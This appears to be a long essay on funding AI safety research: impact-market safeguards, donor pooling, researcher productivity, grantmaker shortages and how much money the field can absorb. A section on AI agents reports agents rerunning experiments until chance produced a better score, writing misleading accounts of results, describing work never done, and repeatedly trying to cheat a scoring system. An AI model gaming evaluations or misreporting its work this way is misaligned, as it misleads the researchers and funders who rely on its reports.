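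One proposed fix is for the final funder to pay no more than the project seemed worth beforehand. In the example, that would be nothing, so investors would stay away if they expected every funder to follow the rule. But they would still expect to profit if they saw more than a 50 per cent chance that somebody would pay the full $1 million after a success. Ten possible buyers, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of breaking the rule, would be enough. The most generous buyer sets the price, so the curse returns at the end of the process. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also warn that a project's success can make its original risks look smaller than they were.

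Another suggestion is to make investors put up collateral, which they lose if the project does harm. Here the collateral would have to exceed $500,000, ten times the project's cost, to remove the expected profit. That amount could also stop good projects. If the disaster would cost only $400,000, the project would produce an average net benefit of $10,000, but nobody would invest with $500,000 at stake. Collateral equal to the possible harm would give the right incentive in both cases, but only if someone could estimate the harm in advance.

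Insurance could cover larger losses than most investors can put up. The insurer would need to charge at least $300,000 for the original project, which would stop it, and at least $40,000 for the milder one, which would leave it barely profitable. But no insurer could compensate everyone for a pandemic. Short selling the certificates (betting against them) doesn't help either, because they are worth $100,000 on average, and anyone who sells them short for less should expect to lose money.

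Impact Markets proposed to screen certificates, cap their value and limit how often people could resell them. A $500,000 cap would remove the expected profit in the example, but also that of a harmless project with an equally small chance of a $1 million success. Screening seems the most practical safeguard, although it brings back much of the work the market was supposed to save. For now, the method is much better suited to projects whose worst likely result is wasted money, such as translating a textbook, than to virus research or a campaign to recruit schoolchildren.

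### What thousands of new donors would change

Anthropic's share listing could create thousands of donors who are each rich enough to pay for a small project alone. If they all judged projects independently, even very bad ones would get funded. A single donor would mistakenly support a project with a true value of −3 only about once in 740 attempts, but at least one of 1,000 independent donors would support it 74 per cent of the time.

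In practice there should be far fewer independent judges. According to *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, most Anthropic employees would rather find a fund manager they trust than evaluate charities themselves. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving already offers pooled funds that individual donors can join. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a *Financial Times* count of just over 60 current and former employees who have publicly promised at least 10 per cent of their income. If thousands of donors gave through ten funds, there would be about ten decisions on each project.

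Pooling also has a drawback. A commenter on *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* complained that the existing funds have similar views and coordinate heavily, which leaves less room for experiments, and praised the FTX Future Fund for letting many individuals distribute its money. Another commenter, who had nearly received one of those grants, agreed that the approach was worth trying again but guessed that it wasted a lot.

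Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for a handful of large funders who compare their judgements. He expects fewer than fifteen to rival Coefficient Giving in size, and thinks a single dominant funder is dangerous because it has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. He acknowledges that he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could gain from this advice. The simple model supports him only if the funders use one another's judgements. A single funder makes the harmful grant 16 per cent of the time. Five who average their estimates make it 1 per cent of the time, but when fifteen decide alone, at least one makes it 93 per cent of the time.

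Thousands of donors can't vote on every grant, but the larger funds could keep a private record of proposals they refused because of possible harm, with their reasons. Other donors need the reasons because a refusal doesn't always indicate danger. The LTFF, for instance, turned down excellent policy proposals because they had little to do with the long-term future. Before paying for a project that other funders have rejected, a new donor should ask those funders whether they thought it was weak, unsuitable or harmful. If several independently feared the same irreversible harm, the donor should wait until somebody has answered their objection.

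## How far research results depend on a few top people

In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Oliver Habryka imagined giving $10 million or more to each of twenty people, which would let them build an "exoskeleton" around themselves, presumably of staff and assistants. The plan makes sense only if some researchers achieve far more than others, a funder can recognise them in advance, and nobody else could do their work. If researchers were nearly equal, a funder could hire whoever was available. If nobody could spot the best early, the funder would have to back many people and wait to see who did well. If others could do the same work, failing to hire a top researcher would matter little.

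### How unequal output is

Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, gathered figures from many kinds of work.

| Measure | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Value of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among successful authors | 46% |
| Citations over a scientist's whole career | 7.2% |
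| Papers over a scientist's whole career | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output in jobs such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

Scientists in the top 1 per cent receive about seven times as many citations as the average scientist. That is a big difference, but tiny compared with the difference among start-ups, and by number of papers, scientists are hardly more unequal than cooks. Both figures for scientists come from a model fitted to 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years, so they leave out everyone who stopped sooner. The figures depend a lot on which group is studied. Among fairly successful authors in the journal *Nature*, the top 1 per cent received 26 per cent of the citations to papers there.

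Whether seven average scientists can replace one star depends on whether their contributions add up. Seven people can label seven times as much data as one, but seven minor papers may not amount to one important discovery. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, describes the O-ring model, in which a project succeeds only if every step goes right. In a ten-step project, someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds 35 per cent of the time, while someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

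Checking can close most of that gap. If a colleague catches every mistake and the weaker researcher gets a second try at each step, the chance of success rises from 35 to 90 per cent, the same as for the stronger researcher working alone. An organisation can therefore make up for a lack of brilliance where mistakes are easy to see, but they are often hard to see in research on a risk that has not yet appeared.

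### Luck and past success

As 80,000 Hours points out, luck could partly explain why some people's careers are much more successful than others', just as a lottery has very unequal results although every ticket had the same chance. A funder who wants future results gains nothing by backing people who were merely lucky.

Daniel and Todd rely mainly on Sinatra and colleagues' (2016) study of the physicists to separate luck from ability. In the study's model, a paper's citations equal *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is the scientist's ability, which stays the same for life, and *p* is luck, which is drawn afresh for each paper. A scientist at the 99th percentile of ability has 2.9 times the median ability, while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck has 9.4 times the median luck.

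On these figures, if a scientist at the 99th percentile of ability and a median scientist each write one paper, the more able scientist's paper gets more citations only 78 per cent of the time. If they each write thirty, the more able scientist gets more total citations over 99 per cent of the time, because luck averages out.

The formula for correcting the optimizer's curse shows how much weight a funder should give an applicant's record, depending on its length. If we measure citations on a logarithmic scale, the record gets a weight of 18 per cent after one paper, 53 per cent after five and 82 per cent after twenty, with the rest going to the average scientist. If a newcomer's only paper has ten times the median number of citations, the funder should expect about 1.5 times the median ability. If an applicant has twenty papers that typically get three times the median, the funder should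 expect about 2.5 times the median ability.

Daniel and Todd say the ability factor can be estimated for scientists at least fifteen years into their careers. That makes it hard for funders of a young field to use, since most of their applicants have written very little. Daniel and Todd did find one much earlier predictor, which is a teenager's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers later and 4.5 per cent more citations. Ten extra points, out of a possible 42, would compound to about 55 per cent more citations.

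The ability factor, *Q*, may also include advantages other than ability, such as a famous name, a rich laboratory or a good university, which could raise the citations to every paper a scientist writes. If so, someone who took over the laboratory might do nearly as well. Daniel and Todd became slightly less confident that predictable differences are very large, though they still guess that such differences are common in complex work.

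### What grant reviewers can predict

Reviewers see more than a list of papers, so they may be better at predicting results. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something that the applicants' records did not show.

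Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, and concluded that the scores predicted productivity poorly. The two findings are compatible. If two papers' expected citations differ by 15 per cent, and luck affects each as much as in the physicists' model, the paper expected to do better will get more citations about 55 per cent of the time. That advantage helps an agency with thousands of grants, but is little help to a funder choosing between two people. Both studies covered only funded grants, so they don't show how many excellent people the reviewers turned away.

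Even finished work is hard to rank. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

A funder who knows this can back more people and use each person's first grant to learn about them. In the 2020 thread, Adam Gleave said that employers avoid applicants who might turn out very good or very bad, because firing people hurts morale. A grant for a period of independent work gives such a person something to show employers. Gleave also said he often saw extremely talented people rejected from AI PhD programs who he was sure would have been admitted a few years earlier. If he is right, part of the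 apparent talent shortage was due to a lack of PhD places.

### What happens when a star dies

Unexpected deaths help researchers estimate how much scientists depend on star collaborators, since no experiment could remove stars at random. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career with collaborators of similar stars who lived. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was largest for those who worked on ideas similar to the star's, which suggests that the star's ideas had mattered more to them than the star's connections.

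So the collaborators kept more than 90% of their output. The star's own future work was also lost, but the study did not count it.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined how whole fields changed after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Collaborators published less in the star's field afterwards, but people who had never worked with the star published roughly 8 per cent more there. Many of them came from other fields and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

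This is evidence against the idea that the best people are irreplaceable, and it suggests a drawback to Habryka's plan. Twenty researchers with $10 million each would hire many of the newcomers to their fields and referee many of the papers, which might make those fields even harder for outsiders to enter.

The comparison with a young field is imperfect. Life science has thousands of well-equipped laboratories whose researchers can move into a neighbouring subject, and the stars in these studies had already opened up their fields before they died. A field with thirty researchers has few people who could take over. If the one person who would have founded a field takes another job instead, there may be no field for outsiders to enter.

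### Team size and grant size

Scientists also rarely work alone any more. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Team papers received more citations than single-author papers, and by the end of the period a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to reach 1,000 citations.

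In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They assessed disruptiveness, or how far a work sets a new direction, using the measure that Chu and Evans later applied to crowded fields. Single authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a paper that ranked in the top 5 per cent for disruptiveness. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it is not simply a result of different people joining each.

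This suggests that funding a large organisation is a good way to develop an existing idea but a poor way to find a new one. Members also matter in ways that their publications don't show. Weidmann and Deming (2020) randomly assigned people to several teams each and found that some consistently made their teams do better than the members' skills predicted. These people scored higher on a test of social intelligence but no higher on IQ. Social skills improved a team's results about as much as IQ did. A funder who looks only for brilliant individuals may therefore overlook people who would make a team of ordinary researchers better.

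Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed the debate over grant size in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that larger grants brought constant or diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns can outweigh large differences in ability. Suppose a researcher's output is ability multiplied by the square root of funding in millions of dollars. Twenty top people with an ability of 1 and $10 million each would together produce 20 × √10, or about 63 units. The same $200 million could instead give 200 people $1 million each, and they would match that output if each had an ability of 0.32. In the physicists' model, the median scientist has 34 per cent of the ability of one at the 99th percentile, so 200 median scientists would produce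 about as much as the top twenty. Finding and judging 200 people would cost more than choosing twenty, but a mistake about any one of them would cost $1 million instead of $10 million.

### Whether AI agents can fill the gap

A shortage of researchers would matter much less if funders could buy research from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one recently published by people. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

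GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then wrote misleading accounts of their results. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still did not fully match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

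Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave an agent six days and thousands of dollars for each, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But they soon abandoned their most ambitious aims after trying them on small or artificial data sets. Their own AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

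Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew an AI had written the versions they were judging. A larger study has since pointed the same way. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine AI agents each tried all 15 with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they described work the agent had never done.

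Results on the honesty check varied greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it. With most of these agents, a funder would still need somebody competent to check nearly everything.

Agents do far better when a computer can score each attempt. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which a weak AI model had to train a stronger one. The score was the share of the stronger model's potential that the training recovered. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000. But the best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The agents had also repeatedly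 tried to cheat the scoring.

### Which work needs exceptional people

The AI companies' own records show a similar division. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

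Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra said all its central ideas came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one had no confidence that people would remain better at developing ideas for long.

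At Anthropic, progress has sped up even though people still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

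Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explain why the work that people still do matters so much. If engineering takes 80 per cent of a project's time and judgement takes 20 per cent, agents that do the engineering a hundred times as fast make the whole project 4.8 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 5 times as fast. Judgement then takes up almost all of the remaining time, so a researcher with good judgement becomes more valuable.

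The agents' failure to match human judgement doesn't mean the work needs a top researcher, though. The researchers who outdid the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had written submissions to a conference that receives many thousands a year. A funder who needs that level of judgement can recruit from a far larger group than Habryka's twenty.

Exceptional people seem most necessary for opening a new line of research, where nobody can tell for years whether it is working and one hidden mistake can ruin the project. They may also be needed to choose the questions for a large team, although one person can do that for many others. They seem much less necessary for repeating published experiments, building data sets, maintaining software and running established safety tests, where a colleague or a computer can catch most errors. Competent staff can do this work if someone skilled designs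 the checks, and AI agents are taking over parts of it. Work in between, such as improving a known method, seems to need experienced researchers but not exceptional ones.

Agents also give funders a new way to spend money without finding more people. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, so giving a hundred safety researchers the same help would cost $60 million a year. Asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40 per cent of their team's staff. But these researchers develop AI systems at a company with enormous computing resources, and nobody has shown that safety researchers elsewhere would gain as much.

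## Finding what runs out first as budgets grow

Money pays for research only if somebody has an idea worth testing, somebody can do the work, and others have time to supervise it, manage it and approve the grant. When one of these is scarce, adding more of the rest achieves little. A funder who plans to spend much more needs to know which one is scarce, and can find out by asking what would change with a little more of each.

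Suppose a fund pays for one-year research projects, and every project needs some of each input.

| Input | Enough for |
|---|---|
| Good ideas | 90 projects |
| Qualified applicants | 80 projects |
| Money | 60 projects |
| Managers | 50 projects |
| Grantmakers' time | 44 projects |
| Mentors | 40 projects |

The fund can support 40 projects, and doubling its money would add none because it is short of mentors. Hiring one more mentor who can supervise four people would add four projects. Hiring a second would add none, because the grantmakers have time to assess only 44 projects. After a single hire, the fund would therefore have to check again what limits its growth.

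One input can partly replace another. For example, money can pay for an assistant who frees some of a mentor's time. One participant in a discussion among grantmakers suggested, as a rough guess, that the value of longtermist work is proportional to money^0.2 × talent^0.6. On that formula, doubling the money raises the value by 15 per cent, and doubling the talent raises it by 52 per cent. Ten times as much money with the same talent raises it by only 58 per cent.

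Another way to compare is to ask how much money an extra person is worth. In July 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, considered people who could find big new projects, run them or evaluate grants. He thought one more such person was typically worth as much as a new donor giving over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For people in supporting roles, his figure was $400,000 to $4 million. These were his own impressions, formed when donors had a lot of unspent money.

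### How fast research groups can grow

In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Adam Gleave estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year while still mentoring new staff properly. More applicants would let them hire better people, but not necessarily more people. The only successful research training he had seen resembled an apprenticeship, such as a doctorate, a residency or work in an experienced team. Organisations that grow faster usually hire people who already have the skills, as software start-ups do with programmers.

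A simple example gives about the same range. Suppose a third of a group's staff can mentor. The group grows by 33 per cent a year if each mentor takes on one newcomer a year, and by 11 per cent if each takes on one every three years. To sustain either rate, a third of the newcomers must become mentors.

| Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Time to grow 31-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6-fold | 36 years |
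| 20% | 6-fold | 19 years |
| 30% | 14-fold | 13 years |
| 60% | 110-fold | 7 years |

The last column uses 31-fold growth because the money available for AI safety grows that much between 2025 and 2028 in the main scenario of *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026). Gleave doubted that better use of senior researchers' time could more than double the growth rate. The bottom row doubles his highest figure, and the field would still need seven years to grow 31-fold.

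The economist Edith Penrose described a similar limit for companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers who have worked together know their firm and each other, and a firm cannot buy that knowledge from outside. New managers acquire it by working with the existing ones, who then have less time for everything else. If each new manager takes up half a year of an experienced manager's time, and experienced managers can spare a tenth of theirs, the management team can grow by 20 per cent a year. At 60 per cent, newcomers would take up 30 per cent of the experienced managers' time, and two-thirds of that would come out of running the existing business.

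Penrose's limit applies to a firm's speed of growth rather than its size. Once the new managers have settled in, they can train others. A funder who hears that an organisation can't use twice as much money this year should therefore ask again next year.

Some programmes grow faster by using mentors who work elsewhere. According to Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, the first cohort of the training programme MATS had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. Even at two cohorts a year, it would have grown by an average of about 70 per cent a year since 2019, when his organisation first funded its forerunner. Most of the mentors have jobs outside MATS, so it could draw on spare time across the field. It accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, which suggests that beginners are not scarce, although many of those it rejects may be unsuited to the work.

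### When money grows faster than people

If a funder spends more on research and the number of researchers stays the same, much of the extra money will go to higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government research spending in the United States had raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This happened because most research spending goes on salaries and the supply of scientists responds slowly to demand. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what the spending achieved might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. For example, if a research budget rises by 10 per cent and pay rises by 4 per cent, the budget buys only 5.8 per cent more work.

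Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that get no government money, so they do less of it. This appears to conflict with a more recent finding, reported in Cobb County Courier's *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*, that an extra dollar of government research spending outside defence leads companies to spend another 20 cents on research. Both findings could be right, because Goolsbee's strongest effects were in defence and some of the 20 cents may have gone into higher pay.

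AI safety charities probably have little influence on the pay of ordinary software engineers, since AI companies employ far more of them. The charities have much more influence on the pay of people who can lead a safety research group or evaluate its work. A sudden increase in funding could lead charities to bid against one another for the same few people, although higher pay should attract others in time.

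Money can also bring in more people than a field can keep. Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66 per cent, or about 11 per cent a year, after adjusting for the rising cost of research. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found no clear evidence that scientific output had sped up. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but they had also done so before the budget increase. The number of postdocs, who work in other scientists' laboratories after finishing a doctorate, rose rapidly, while the number of scientists leading projects barely changed.

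After peaking in 2004, the budget had fallen by 10.9 per cent in real terms by 2007. The success rate for first-time applicants fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006, and the rate for experienced applicants fell from 35 to 24 per cent. Scientists responded by submitting more proposals, which gave reviewers more work when there was less money to award.

The doubling was near the bottom of Gleave's range for annual growth, so its speed alone probably doesn't explain the damage. Newcomers would have had trouble even if the budget had stayed at its peak. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year. To double in five years, it has to recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to stay there. About two-thirds of the openings disappear without any budget cut, while people who began training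 during the boom are still finishing.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steadier growth because they assume disruption increases faster than the size of an expansion. If opening *n* laboratories in a year causes *n*² units of disruption, opening ten at once causes 100 units, while opening two a year for five years causes 20. In a shorter article, *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), they suggest adding a little to each grant for a reserve that could support researchers when growth slows. AI safety groups would need a larger reserve than most, since much of their money depends on share prices.

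Nobody knows what American biomedicine would have achieved without the doubling, as Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge. Jaffe concludes in *Double research funding?* that the doubling hurt life scientists. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls its effects "mixed, at best" and recommends gradual increases, along with experiments on how to spend the money. But gradual growth delays some research, which may be acceptable to funders of medicine but not to a donor who expects dangerous AI systems within five years.

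### From a surplus to a shortage and back

The scarce resource in longtermist work has changed at least twice since 2020. In the LTFF thread that year, Jonas Vollmer thought the fund was limited mainly by its capacity to make grants, but said this could change within months. In July 2021, Todd estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to effective altruism and were giving away about $420 million, or roughly 1 per cent, a year.

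Todd illustrated the surplus with partly invented numbers. If $50 billion earned 2 per cent a year, donors could spend $1 billion a year forever. Employing 30 per cent of the movement's 7,500 or so active members at $100,000 a year each would cost $225 million a year, leaving $775 million unspent. He concluded that the movement was short of people who could devise, manage or vet large projects. He also warned that FTX, one of the two largest sources of the money, could easily lose 80 per cent of its value.

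FTX collapsed sixteen months later. Some people who had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations then had to compete for much less money. A forum user later guessed that hundreds might have made career changes they regretted. In 2023 the LTFF appealed for donations because it had more good applications than it could pay for. An extra million dollars would have paid for several good projects that year, but would have changed little in 2021.

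A shortage of money can also leave a field unprepared for the next surplus. Gooen said in 2020 that people who expect small grants design organisations that work best when small, and that he had done so himself.

By 2026 money was plentiful again, but grantmakers were scarce. That March a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on finding and assessing AI safety grants. If they handled $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff, to three grant investigators, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. The organisation judged that its grants did about as much good per dollar as before. This is unusually direct evidence about the value of expanding grantmaking, though the funder was assessing its own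 grants.

In spring 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams, appealed for people to apply for grantmaking jobs. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The benefit of hiring someone is therefore smaller than the amount of money they move. If work that starts a year late is worth 20 per cent less, making $30 million in grants one year sooner is worth about as much as $6 million in extra grants. The benefit is larger if the money would otherwise wait several years, or if the danger might arrive before it is spent.

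### Whether good organisations still lack money

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: METR, MATS, Apollo, Palisade and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could make similar grants just as easily if these were good, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop making them if they were bad enough to do net harm.

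Muehlhauser replied that an organisation doing good work may still lack money for several reasons. It may want more independence from Coefficient Giving, and money from other donors is harder to find. It may have useful plans that fall below Coefficient Giving's funding bar. It may be waiting for a review, or it may have become able to use more money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to investigate it again. He added that much of the new staff's time would go to active grantmaking, in which they design a project and recruit its founder. This takes far longer than judging an application.

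The waiting and the missed reviews support his claim that grantmakers are scarce. A group that wants independence needs more money from other donors, so more staff at Coefficient Giving would not help it much. A group whose plans fall below the funding bar needs better ways to spend money.

Quick grants may do some good but less per dollar than carefully prepared ones, a possibility that Alexander's choice between good grants and harmful ones leaves out. They could still be the better use of a grantmaker's time. Suppose a quick $5 million grant takes a week to review and does 0.7 units of good per million dollars, while a carefully prepared grant of the same size takes ten weeks and does 2 units per million. The quick grant does 3.5 units of good per week of work, and the carefully prepared one does 1. A funder short of money should choose the carefully prepared grant, while one short of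 staff should make quick grants until it runs out of organisations it knows well enough to fund this way.

That could happen soon. Alexander's five examples would absorb $50 million, about 5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026, though the full list is presumably longer. Coefficient Giving could test his view by giving some established grantees an extra 20 per cent without a new investigation, then checking a year later whether the extra money had achieved as much as its usual grants.

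Alexander also asked why a field with so many bright young people had trouble hiring. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker had told him that experienced people who could manage others were harder to find. Muehlhauser said his team had hired several people straight from university or during graduate study, and a commenter observed that those he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said the team could take on only as many such people as its managers could supervise. The shortage of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving therefore seems to be partly a shortage of managers, as Penrose would have expected.

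### How much money the field can absorb

In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, annual funding for AI safety rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat. The new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly in 2028, and cannot use the full amount until 2033. By then donors have accumulated about $20 billion that they could not spend well.

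Coefficient Giving's own figures are hard to reconcile with the model's estimates. It committed $351 million to AI in 2025, well above the model's total for all funders that year. It expected to commit about $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the model's estimate of what the whole field can absorb in 2028.

Different definitions explain some of the gap. PierreChuzeville's model counts only "strict AI safety", which may leave out some of the security work and training that Coefficient Giving pays for. Coefficient Giving's totals are also commitments rather than a single year's spending. If its $1 billion paid for three years of work, it would add about $333 million a year, which is below the model's limit. But if grantees spend most of it within a year, either the limit is too low or Coefficient Giving is already spending faster than the field can use money well. We can't tell which from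 the sums alone, because they don't show what the grants achieved.

The model uses much higher growth rates than Gleave did, although it may look pessimistic. The amount the field can absorb rises by about 61 per cent a year until 2028, then by about 49 per cent a year. At Gleave's highest rate of 30 per cent a year, the field could absorb $0.48 billion in 2028 and would not reach $6.84 billion until 2038.

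Gleave estimated how fast organisations could take on people, but spending per person can also rise. If each researcher spent three times as much, perhaps because of AI agents, staff would need to grow only tenfold, which at 30 per cent a year would take nine years instead of 13. New organisations can also add to the total, provided that their founders don't leave the older ones short of mentors.

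The amount of money arriving is just as uncertain. In the model, increasing the founders' stake in Anthropic by one percentage point adds about $326 million a year, more than the model's total for 2025. PierreChuzeville describes the model as a scenario rather than a forecast.

### What happened to charities that received very large gifts

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune came from Amazon shares, has given thousands of charities large sums to spend however and whenever they like. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), in *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, argue that her gifts show existing charities could absorb AI wealth too. Both writers help run a job-training charity that would like to receive some of that wealth.

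Their main evidence is a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey of leaders of 813 charities that had received Scott's money. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 per cent of the charity's previous year's budget. Only 2 per cent of the leaders reported a major challenge with the gift, 17 per cent reported a minor one, and nearly 90 per cent saw no negative consequences. Half said it had made fundraising easier, which counts against the worry that other donors would withdraw.

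Leaders who hope for another gift have reasons to speak well of the first. Only 43 per cent of those invited responded, and the researchers could not check whether struggling charities were less likely to do so. The center received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. Scott's team had selected charities with stable finances, experienced leaders and several years of results, so the findings may not apply to new organisations.

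Tax records, which do not depend on the leaders' opinions, show that the median recipient's expenses had grown by nearly 50 per cent two years after the gift, compared with about 25 per cent at similar charities. The recipient's growth works out to 14 to 22 per cent a year, depending on whether it began in the year before the gift or the year the gift arrived. Even with most of a year's budget in hand, these charities grew within the range that Gleave thought possible for a research group.

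The recipients avoided trouble partly by spending slowly. Charities that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent 60 per cent by mid-2024, and recipients' cash reserves covered twice as many months of expenses as those of similar charities. The study is good evidence that a well-run charity can receive a very large gift without harm if it has no deadline for spending it. It is weaker evidence on whether a field can spend 31 times as much within three years, because only 8 per cent of the recipients were research organisations and most had not yet run out of the money. Fortune (2025) quotes the study's caution that the full effects could take decades to understand.

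### Whether good options run out

A field could have all the mentors and managers it needed and still run out of good ways to spend money. Whether it would depends partly on which of the two views described in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) is right. On the minimal view, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology, but the best opportunities might run out once the world spent, say, 2 per cent of its income on them. On the expansive view, the far future matters in nearly every decision, there are many different ways to improve it, and good options would remain even if the world spent over half its income on them. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual arguments support only the minimal view, though the expansive one may be true.

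They illustrate the question with logarithmic returns, where every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The good done by the next dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so it falls to a tenth when spending rises tenfold. They assume the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risks, or 0.001 per cent of its income.

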